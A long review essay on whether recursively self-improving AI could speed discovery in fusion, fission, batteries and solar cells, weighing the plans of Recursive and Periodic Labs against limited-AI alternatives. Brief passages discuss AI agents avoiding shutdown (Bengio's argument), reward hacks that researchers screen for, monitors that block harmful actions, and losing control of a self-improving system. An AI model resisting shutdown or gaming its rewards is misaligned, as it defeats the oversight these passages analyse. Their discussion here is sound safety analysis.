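# Using recursively self-improving AI for scientific discovery in energy, materials and batteries: prospects and risks

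## Recursive self-improvement and the path from a new material to a working power source

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. Some AI developers hope to build such a system and use it for research in physics, chemistry and materials, including work on fusion and fission reactors, batteries and solar cells. Nearly all the evidence on self-improving AI comes from software. A new energy material has to be synthesized, tested, manufactured and approved by regulators before it can be used in a working power source, and much of the disagreement about the proposal comes from this difference between software and physical materials.

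### What the term means

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then do the same, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would be designing them. The first machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations omit this condition, but a book extract on the reading site Bookmate includes it.

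Good's argument depends on a premise he did not spell out, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. Without it, a machine could be smarter than its designers and still find the next improvement so much harder that progress slows. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the thesis alongside formulations from more than two dozen other publications, including a 2007 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky that contains the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

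People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found agreement only that the term refers to feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Some writers apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. METR's researchers stopped using the term in a technical sense because they found it too confusing.

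Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham also quotes, separates a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes the laboratories that build it steadily more productive. The first is full recursive self-improvement, while the second is partial, because people still choose the goals and judge the results. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the company's recent gains, but The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the partial form, with AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes heavy use of AI in research where people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. According to Huxiu's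 *递归自我改进* (2026), a long technical review on a Chinese business site, full recursive self-improvement had not been reached as of late November 2026.

Observers disagree about whether the partial form is the beginning of the full one. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see fairly ordinary tools used in work that people direct.

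A more exact definition helps here. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k); Φ(k) )

where X(k) is the thing under improvement at version k, Φ(k) is the feedback on how well it did, and I(k) is the "improver", the machinery that proposes changes, tests them and keeps some. Suppose a model trains on its own correct answers and gets better at mathematics. X has improved, but if the training procedure stays fixed, so has I, and the next round may yield less than the last. Improvement becomes recursive when I is itself among the things that improve. A system can therefore get better for many rounds without getting any better at improving, and a rising score on its own cannot tell the two apart.

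### Software, chips and factories

AI progress could feed on itself through software, through chips, or through energy and factories.

The software loop depends least on the physical world because it can run on a fixed stock of computers. AI researchers look for better algorithms, which let the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, to continue the search. Several economists and forecasters in Cunningham's collection call the runaway case a "software intelligence explosion".

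In the chip loop, AI designs better processors, which then run more AI. Huxiu cites an OpenAI figure of up to about 14% improvement in a chip design, on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. A fabrication plant still has to make the chip before the design adds any computing power.

The widest loop runs through the whole economy. AI raises output, some of which pays for power stations, chip plants and more computers, and these support more AI. Energy research belongs to this loop because a cheap new power source would let its owners run more machines, but only as fast as somebody could build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names electricity supply, chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that could stall AI progress even if the models kept getting better.

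Whether growth from any loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let S be the level of technology and suppose that, for a given research effort, its growth rate is proportional to S^(−β). If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth slows unless effort rises to compensate. If β is zero, growth is exponential. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next one easier, and S reaches infinity in finite time. Davidson and colleagues, in a 2026 paper Cunningham quotes, call this last case a "mathematical singularity". Nobody expects a physical quantity to become infinite, but the equation shows that the argument is about whether feedback from the loops outweighs diminishing returns. METR's researchers, who built models of this kind with seven other economists, describe their parameter estimates as very loose and say they cannot rule out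 a long and rapid acceleration.

### Agents, verifiers and self-driving laboratories

A *research agent* is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out research over many steps with little human input. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies a language model as an agent if it has tools and memory and acts and observes in a loop until it meets a stopping condition. A model that only answers one question does not qualify.

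A *verifier* is any check a system uses to determine whether an answer is right. It can be a simulation, a physical test, or a program that checks a proof. Chen and colleagues use the word only for checks guaranteed to be sound and call the rest "judges". This is sensible in computer science, but it leaves materials research with almost no verifiers. They rank the available signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher.

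One reason is how the models are trained. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker marks the answer, and training makes text like that which led to correct answers more likely. Without a cheap and trustworthy checker, the model has nothing to learn from. Salvaggio infers that progress on such tasks need not carry over to the other abilities a self-improving system would need. Even in software, checking can be the main expense. Verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost in work on what Huxiu calls the "RSI tax".

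In a *closed loop*, the result of each experiment determines the next one without human intervention. Huxiu describes a small physical example in which a system called JARVIS took an electronic filter for 60-hertz signals through such a loop on its own and reached 50.6 decibels of attenuation in the first round.

A *self-driving laboratory* does this with robots and software that chooses, runs and analyses the experiments. Typically, the software keeps a statistical model of how a property, such as conductivity, depends on the recipe. It picks a recipe that looks promising or whose result is very uncertain, the robots make and measure the sample, and the software updates the model and picks again. This loop improves a material but may leave the AI that runs it unchanged, so it isn't recursive self-improvement. It also improves only the properties its instruments measure, so a laboratory that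 tests only conductivity can spend months improving a powder that falls apart inside a battery.

### One electrolyte, from idea to product

A *candidate* is a material or design that someone has predicted will work but nobody has yet made and tested. Energy technologies all go through roughly the same stages to become products: prediction, synthesis, measurement, a working device, scale-up, licensing and construction. Battery materials illustrate these stages well, although batteries store energy rather than generate it.

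A battery's electrolyte carries ions between the two electrodes while blocking electrons. In ordinary lithium-ion cells it is a flammable liquid. One solid that might replace it is Li6PS5Cl, a lithium argyrodite that Deiseroth and colleagues reported in 2008.

**Prediction.** The idea for this family came by analogy with the mineral argyrodite, a silver germanium sulfide in which silver ions move easily and lithium can replace the silver. A computer search would instead calculate the energy of the proposed crystal and compare it with that of every mixture of known compounds of the same elements. If some mixture has lower energy, the crystal tends to break down into it. Further simulations estimate how readily lithium ions move through the crystal and at what voltages it reacts. Li6PS5Cl is slightly unstable by the standard energy test, so a search with a strict cut-off would have rejected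 it, even though chemists make it routinely.

**Synthesis.** Chemists mill lithium sulfide, phosphorus sulfide and lithium chloride together and heat the mixture. They have to keep moist air out, because water reacts with the product and releases hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. Lithium can move at different speeds through samples with the same formula, because heating and cooling affect how the chloride and sulfide ions share the sites in the crystal.

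**Measurement.** X-ray diffraction shows whether the crystal has the intended structure. To measure conductivity, researchers press the powder into a pellet of thickness L and area A, apply a small alternating voltage across a range of frequencies, and work out the resistance R. The conductivity is L/(R·A). When Ohno and colleagues sent identical sets of argyrodite samples to several laboratories in 2020, the results for the most conductive sample ranged from 1.3 to 5.8 millisiemens per centimetre. An AI system that learns from published values has the same scatter in its training data.

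Most of the trouble in building a working device starts where the electrolyte meets the electrodes. Calculations put the stable range of Li6PS5Cl at roughly 1.7 to 2 volts against lithium metal, but the positive electrode of a good cell works at around 4 volts, so engineers coat the grains of that electrode with a thin protective layer. Lithium can also grow through the solid electrolyte in filaments and short the cell. The electrodes swell and shrink until they lose contact with the electrolyte, so laboratories often squeeze their test cells under pressures that would be awkward to maintain in a car. Despite these problems, a Samsung team reported in 2020 that a small pouch cell with an argyrodite electrolyte had lasted 1,000 charging cycles.

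**Scale-up** is the work of turning a laboratory sample into a product that can be made in quantity at an acceptable cost. A manufacturer needs tonnes of powder rather than grams, and has to form it into thin, even sheets rather than thick pellets. The factory air must be very dry, and lithium sulfide is expensive. A flaw that spoils one cell in fifty could ruin a manufacturer, though it would only be a nuisance to a research group.

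**Licensing.** Licensing a battery mostly means certifying it. Lithium cells must pass a series of United Nations transport tests, including heat, vibration, shock and short circuits, and carmakers add tests of their own. Licensing a nuclear reactor is much more demanding, because its developer needs a regulator's permission to build and operate it and must supply evidence of how fuel and structural materials behave under radiation.

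**Construction.** Someone then has to pay for the factory, equip it and bring it up to full output. Cells meant for the electricity grid also need a storage plant, which requires a site, power electronics and a grid connection.

The method of verification changes as a new material is developed into a working power source. Simulations can screen a great many candidates without any lab work. Later, the only conclusive way to check whether a battery pack will survive years of use, or whether a factory can make it at a profit, is to build the pack or the factory and run it. These later stages also tend to be slow.

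### What still holds back the four technologies

Each of the four technologies is stuck at a different point on this road.

A fusion power plant must keep its fuel hot and confined well enough to generate more electricity than it consumes, and do so reliably for years. Its walls must withstand intense neutron bombardment. A plant that burns tritium, a scarce and radioactive form of hydrogen, must also breed its own supply from lithium. Nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of a power station.

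Fission reactors already work, and the main obstacle in many countries is how much they cost and how long they take to build. The two newest units at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. New designs need fuels and materials that have been through long irradiation tests, and most countries with reactors still have no permanent repository for spent fuel.

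*Batteries.* No single chemistry yet combines high energy density, long life, fast charging, safety and low cost, and improving one of these often worsens another. Lithium metal electrodes would store more energy but tend to grow filaments. Grid storage that can supply power for days is still too expensive for most uses.

*Perovskite solar cells* use a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as thin films at low temperature. Small laboratory cells turn more than a quarter of the sunlight that hits them into electricity. But they degrade under heat, moisture and light, whereas buyers expect a silicon panel to last 25 years or more. Efficiency also drops as the cells get larger, and the most efficient ones contain lead.

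## The case for building self-improving AI first and then turning it to energy

The company most closely identified with this plan is Recursive, which the computer scientist Richard Socher founded with seven colleagues. It wants to build an AI that improves itself until it is very good at AI research, and then apply it to the other sciences. The Decoder reported that investors had put in $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, and in July 2026 Amazon announced a $410 million computing deal with the company.

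Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quotes Socher's short version of the argument: "AI is code, and AI can code." A system that writes code can work on itself, and Socher thinks that closing this loop properly would automate the scientific method. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, Socher says the system would automate AI research ideas first and "eventually any kind of research ideas, even eventually in the physical domains".

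### The Eureka machine

In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a July talk to AI engineers, Socher (2026) called the goal a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions. The case for it starts with a point Socher takes from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who argued in the 1960s that as science splits into more specialities, each has fewer people to work on it. A machine might do the equivalent of putting a million researchers on every niche problem, which is impossible with people. Socher also borrows Karl Popper's picture of science as a kind of natural selection, in which theories compete and tests eliminate the weak ones. On that view, a research machine needs a supply of ideas and a way to test them.

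The machine has four parts: existing knowledge, so that it does not reinvent what people already know; measurement data from the sciences; simulations of what nobody can yet measure; and physical laboratories, which run experiments when the other parts fail or a result needs a final test. A swarm of AI agents works across all four.

The agents propose a change, write the code or set up the experiment, run it, and check whether the result is real. According to Socher, this check includes looking for random variation and for "reward hacks", ways of getting a good score without doing the task. The outcome guides the choice of the next experiment. The system runs many such threads at once and combines the promising ones.

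One good reason to start with AI research is that its experiments run on computers, so the whole cycle can proceed without a robot or a furnace. Another is that models had become much better at long coding tasks in the six to eight months before the talk. Socher also cites the history of language software. Linguists once chose which features of a sentence the software should look for, and results improved when neural networks learned the features themselves. AI engineers still make many such choices by hand, and Socher expects similar gains from automating them.

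The argument is weaker on simulation, because a simulation can only check an answer against the physics it contains. Socher holds that the machine can verify and then solve anything it can simulate, but a strict simulation would have rejected the electrolyte Li6PS5Cl.

In the talk, Socher describes past bursts of growth as exponentials that flattened into S-curves, and he presents self-improving AI as the next S-curve. According to its publisher, his book *The Eureka Machine* (September 2026) predicts a century's worth of breakthroughs in the next decade and a superintelligence that improves itself until it reaches theoretical limits.

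The fields Socher listed in the talk ranged from physics and chemistry to medicine and economics, but did not include energy. The explicit promise to work on energy comes from GV, Google's venture capital arm, which co-led Recursive's funding round and stands to profit if the company succeeds. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes a first goal of training a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", initially for AI research. After that, GV expects the team to take on problems that include new battery chemistries and fusion physics.

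### Recursive's first results

Recursive has published three results as early evidence for the approach. Its report *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which has the same title as the talk, compares the results with the previous records.

| Test | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Train the best small language model possible on a small computing budget (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
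| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 programs for graphics processors (1.0 is the estimated hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

In the NanoChat test, the system searched for a day or two, giving each candidate model five minutes of training. It lowered bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 3%, which is equivalent to reaching the old record 1.3 times as fast. The system added lookup tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads) and fed them into the model's attention layers. Socher presents this as a real idea rather than a tuning of settings, although Recursive's report connects it to existing techniques. Recursive removed reward hacks from the earlier record before comparing the results, and repeated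 its own result with ten random seeds.

The NanoGPT gain is smaller, but people had already worked hard on that test. They had cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3 by May 2025, and had set 83 records by the time Recursive reported its result. Socher said in the talk that Recursive's time was about 70 seconds, while the report lists 77.5 seconds and the company's code repository lists 77.3. Official timing is still pending.

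The third test concerns kernels, the small programs that carry out a graphics processor's calculations. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a well-optimised standard version. Recursive's system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware limit and beat the best leaderboard results in all four kernel categories. Socher said that nobody on the team was a kernel specialist and that they had worked with Nvidia, an investor in Recursive, to rule out reward hacks.

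Socher says this is "not actual RSI". The system improved other programs but not itself, which Socher elsewhere calls "just improvement". For Socher, full recursive self-improvement requires a system that recognises its own shortcomings, has access to everything from its training to the software around it, and rewrites all of this in its next version.

The results may not even carry over to training large models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related NanoGPT speedrun, some lasting eight days. The company, which trains AI models itself, chose the task for its fast feedback and has no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale up or be used in real training. All three of Recursive's tests also give fast feedback, because a computer can score every attempt in minutes, which it could not do for a battery that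 has to last ten years.

### Periodic Labs and the loop through matter

Rohan Pandey, who moved from OpenAI to the start-up Periodic Labs, thinks a self-improvement loop made only of software will run short of computing power. *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (Pandey, 2025) builds on an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" from seventy years of AI research is that general methods that exploit more computation beat clever designs. Pandey says people who expect AI to improve itself through algorithms alone are forgetting this lesson. An AI doing research has to test its ideas by training models, and a few agents running such experiments would soon use up the available processors. Further progress would then require better chips and more electricity.

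Pandey therefore wants AI to work on compute and energy directly. His example is a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance below some critical temperature. Periodic would train a language model further on condensed-matter physics and reward it for proposing materials with a higher critical temperature. A simulation would give quick feedback on each proposal, or robots would make the material and measure it. Pandey argues that because results in physics can be verified, AI can improve at it step by step as readily as at math or coding.

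Contrary Research (2026), the research arm of a venture capital firm, describes how Periodic hopes to do this. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led materials work at Google DeepMind, founded the company in May 2025 and raised $300 million that September. ChatGPT learned partly from people's judgements of its answers. Fedus and Çubuk want to use experiments instead, so that when a furnace result differs from a simulation's prediction, it counts as evidence against the simulation.

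They also think the data they need does not exist. Published values for the energy needed to form a compound are too noisy to train a good model, and chemists seldom publish failed syntheses, so a model trained on journals has few failures to learn from. Periodic's first laboratory makes its own data by mixing and heating powders, which is simple enough for existing robots and can produce many superconductors and magnets.

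According to the launch statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, better superconductors could allow power grids with minimal losses, and automated materials design has "the potential to accelerate Moore's Law, space travel, and nuclear fusion". Many fusion machines use superconducting magnets to confine their fuel, so better superconductors could plausibly help fusion too.

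This loop is much longer than Socher's. Each experiment can improve the model immediately, but extra computing power for the next round has to wait for the factories. Periodic's first reported customers are in the semiconductor industry, which is at least close to the chip end of the loop.

### Is AI progress short of compute and energy?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems at first to contradict Pandey. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan says that outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. The strongest models may have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to *backslashN's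 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from models with nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three such models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. This suggests that progress doesn't depend only on larger pretraining runs, although reinforcement learning also needs computing power.

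Pandey's claim is about the computing power that researchers need to find better algorithms, while Kaplan's figures are for training the released models. A company might try thousands of ideas on its processors and then train a fairly cheap model with the few that worked, so Kaplan's figures do not show how much the search cost. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

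Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the two inputs. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's AI research to AI itself. Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once this is counted. One of the models he uses, from Ryan Greenblatt, is

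software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If L rises tenfold and C stays fixed, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. If both rise tenfold, so does progress. In this model, a shortage of processors slows the software loop considerably but never stops it, so Pandey is right about the direction and probably overstates the effect.

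Part of what people call algorithmic progress may also be better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's threshold, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. If it does, Periodic's founders have another argument for collecting data that nobody else has.

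For now, the leading companies can get more processors by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the most prominent developers together probably use less than half of all AI compute. Within a few years, their share could become so large that global chip production limits how fast they can grow. Pandey's shortage would then be more serious than it is today.

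The evidence on electricity is mixed as well. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would more than double their electricity use to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI. It also warned that slow connections to strained grids and long waits for equipment could delay about a fifth of planned data centres.

Energy does constrain AI, as Pandey says. But a data centre waiting for a grid connection needs transformers, cables and permits, all of which engineers already know how to produce or obtain. A new superconductor might help the grids of the 2040s, but it would probably do little to shorten connection queues in 2030.

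### The argument, premise by premise

The hope behind both companies predates them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guessed that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The essay mentions clean energy only briefly, as one of the technologies AI might improve to limit climate change. Amodei assumes powerful AI exists, whether or not it built itself, and rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, because hardware and experiments take time.

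Neither Socher nor Pandey sets out the case for energy as a formal argument, but its strongest form needs something like the following premises.

1. AI can take over AI research. This premise has gained the most support. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, although its most senior staff also decide which problems are worth working on, and that is harder to automate. The company's filing to go public warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has already crossed the threshold. This is still partial self-improvement.

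2. Each improvement makes enough further improvement possible. Ajeya Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli's estimate is a reason to expect less from software alone. Another is that some algorithms only pay off in very large training runs, so a system with a fixed stock of processors can't benefit from them fully. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point but guesses that the effect is small. There is also a puzzle in OpenAI's figures. METR estimates that the company's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measured capabilities did not speed up to match.

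3. Skill at AI research carries over to physics and chemistry. Socher's plan depends on this, and Anthropic also expects research skill to transfer. Periodic's founders are more cautious about their own, much narrower version. According to Contrary Research, they acknowledge that it is an open question how well a model trained on superconductivity data will do on magnetism, let alone on something as distant as fluid mechanics.

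4. The system can check its answers about matter quickly and cheaply. Pandey's example suits the premise because a laboratory can measure a critical temperature soon after making a sample. A reward for high critical temperature says nothing about whether the material is brittle or too expensive to turn into wire.

5. A lack of discoveries is what holds energy technology back. The IEA's findings count against this premise for the next few years, at least where data centres are concerned. It is more plausible for fusion, whose developers still need materials that can withstand years of neutron bombardment. Amodei's essay suggests asking of any task how much extra intelligence would help and what else would limit progress. A licensing process or a building site may leave rather little for intelligence to do.

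6. People can keep control of the system while it improves. GV vouches for the founders' commitment to safety, which is weak evidence from an investor. Kaplan, whose company is itself close to automating much of its research, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain researchers are about alignment.

7. Building the AI first is faster than working on energy directly. Suppose direct work would take T years, while the AI takes D years to build and then does the same work m times as fast. Starting with the AI is quicker if D + T/m < T, or D < T(1 − 1/m). To take invented numbers, if T is 20 years and m is 5, the AI could take almost 16 years to build and still come out ahead. If licensing and construction keep m down to 1.25, it has to be ready in less than 4.

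Pandey's plan depends less on the last premise, because Periodic's laboratory works on materials from the start. Socher's plan does require a wait, though other people can continue energy research in the meantime. The choice is then mostly about where to put money and talent, and whether the self-improving system is worth the risk.

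## The case for limiting AI to energy research, and the case for not building self-improving AI

Socher's company would build a general self-improving system first and apply it to energy later. Some researchers and officials would instead use AI for batteries, reactors and grids now, without building such a system, and would limit the AI's knowledge or what it can do without human approval. Others mainly want to prevent the development of recursively self-improving AI, at least until someone knows how to control it.

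### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued for limits in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). If a system kept getting smarter, people would have to contain and align it again after every improvement, indefinitely. Every company, start-up and government with such a system would have to do this, and Suleyman says he has met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how they could.

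He proposes "humanist superintelligence" instead, meaning AI that far outperforms people on particular problems but has limited autonomy. Energy is one of his three proposed uses. He predicts that renewable power and storage will be cheap and abundant before 2040, with AI helping to design lighter, cheaper batteries and carbon-negative materials. He also expects AI to help remove carbon dioxide from the air on a useful scale and "finally crack fusion power".

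Suleyman's evidence that a focused system can perform so well comes from medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. But each case had a known answer, unlike the search for a new battery material. MAI-DxO is also less narrow than it looks, because Microsoft limited its task but built it on general-purpose language models that can do many other tasks.

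The essay doesn't explain how to keep an energy system within its field. Another of Suleyman's three uses, a personal AI companion for everyone, isn't narrow. He may worry more about autonomy than breadth. The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026) reports his view that an AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would amount to a new species.

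### The Genesis Mission and FORUM-AI

The US government is already funding AI for science and energy. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The mission aims to make American research and engineering twice as productive and influential within ten years (Department of Energy, 2025). The department wants to connect supercomputers, laboratories, data and AI systems in one platform, which would span its 17 national laboratories, according to Power Magazine.

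Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, puts the size of the mission at $5 billion. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 new awards worth $159 million. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will use one award to build a simulation, or "digital twin", of its SPARC fusion machine to plan and improve how the machine runs. Another project will map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. Others have little to do with energy, including one on the structure of RNA.

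Progress towards the main goal will be hard to judge, because the department could count papers, patents or products and get a different answer each time. IFP, a think tank, wants the department to offer quantifiable outcomes and Congress to insist on concrete goals. Funding is also disputed. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the mission's head, Darío Gil, rejects claims that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission.

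FORUM-AI is the mission's project closest to finding a better electrolyte. It is a four-year, $10 million collaboration between three national laboratories and two universities. According to Berkeley Lab, which leads it, the system will evaluate hundreds of hypotheses in parallel by running simulations on supercomputers. It will then give a target, such as how well a battery material should withstand repeated charging, to the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. After each round, FORUM-AI will analyse the results and automatically send the next experiments to the robots.

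To help keep its claims about materials accurate, FORUM-AI will look up known properties in a database instead of relying on a language model's memory, and use standard physics simulations for unknown ones. Researchers will be able to read its plans and change or discard them. Yet Anubhav Jain, who leads the project, hopes to build an "end-to-end autonomous platform". FORUM-AI is therefore limited in its field but not, in the long run, in its autonomy, whereas Suleyman wants to limit both.

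The Genesis Mission as a whole also relies on general AI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, with $200 million from OpenAI and further support from Anthropic and Google. Much of the work will probably run on models from companies that are also automating AI research. The mission is therefore a good test of whether AI applied to energy can produce results, but a poor example of a government choosing limited AI over general AI, because it is helping to create demand for both.

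### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would limit an AI's goals rather than its knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from agents, which are systems that act in the world to achieve goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals.

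The system combines a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Both parts work with several theories at once, so the system can report its uncertainty instead of settling on one explanation too early.

To see how this could support laboratory work, suppose that samples of the electrolyte Li6PS5Cl conduct differently and there are two explanations: one batch cooled faster, or moist air got into it. The system gives each theory T a probability based on the existing data. It then looks for the experiment e whose result Y should reduce the uncertainty most:

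gain(e) = H(T) − E[ H(T | Y, e) ]

H(T) is the entropy of the theories, a measure of uncertainty, and the last term is the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment. If the two theories are equally likely, H(T) is one bit. An experiment provides no information if both theories predict the same result, and the full bit if their predictions never overlap, because any result would then rule out one of them. People run the chosen experiment, add the result to the data and repeat the process.

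There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a second network to propose informative ones. The system would generate the training data itself by picking a possible experiment, assuming that one of its theories is true, and sampling a result. This method doesn't require an agent that is rewarded for changing the world.

A battery company wants a better electrolyte more than a better theory. It could ask the AI which formulation is most likely to conduct well, and the AI would still only be answering a question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of agency could return if the company asked for a complete plan to reach some target. They suggest having a second copy of the system estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance exceeds a threshold.

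Three features should keep the system from developing goals of its own. It trains on a fixed dataset and gets no reward for the effects of its answers. It keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect, which removes any advantage in making a self-fulfilling prediction.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, training of this kind is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would get past the safety check only if the predictor underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Such patterns are rare among the possible predictors, and nothing in the training directly favours them. The system also learns to treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, rather than as fact, so it can explain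 human goals without adopting them.

The proof requires software that separates claims from facts, and the paper specifies what that software must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on the predictor. The last exclusion matters because someone could easily turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, doing it and feeding back the result. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says it is already researching agentic extensions.

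### Could general systems outrun limited ones?

Limiting AI slows research. A laboratory that waits for a person to approve each experiment will complete fewer rounds than one whose software can order the next batch at any hour. A company with a general system that improves itself might make faster progress than either, and might solve battery problems with ideas from chip design or pure mathematics that a specialised model would never connect to them.

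Suleyman concedes much of this. He describes a "collective action problem" in which less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He writes that overcoming it will take coordination among companies and governments, but he proposes no mechanism beyond openness and a willingness to talk. Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing that competition selects for more autonomous AI. They hope that a safe way to get most of the benefits would make global rules easier to agree on.

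LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, less than a twentieth of what Recursive raised (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Canada's government has since promised support, and *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports plans for more than 200 staff.

For energy research alone, it might not matter much if limited AI were slower than general AI. If a general system found a better electrolyte two years earlier, both electrolytes would still need years of testing and factory building, and a limited system that started today could have a head start. The objection is much more serious for safety. Limited AI can replace self-improving AI in energy research, but it can't prevent anyone from building self-improving AI, and a laboratory that uses only limited AI isn't protected if a company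 elsewhere loses control of a general system.

### Leaving the loop open

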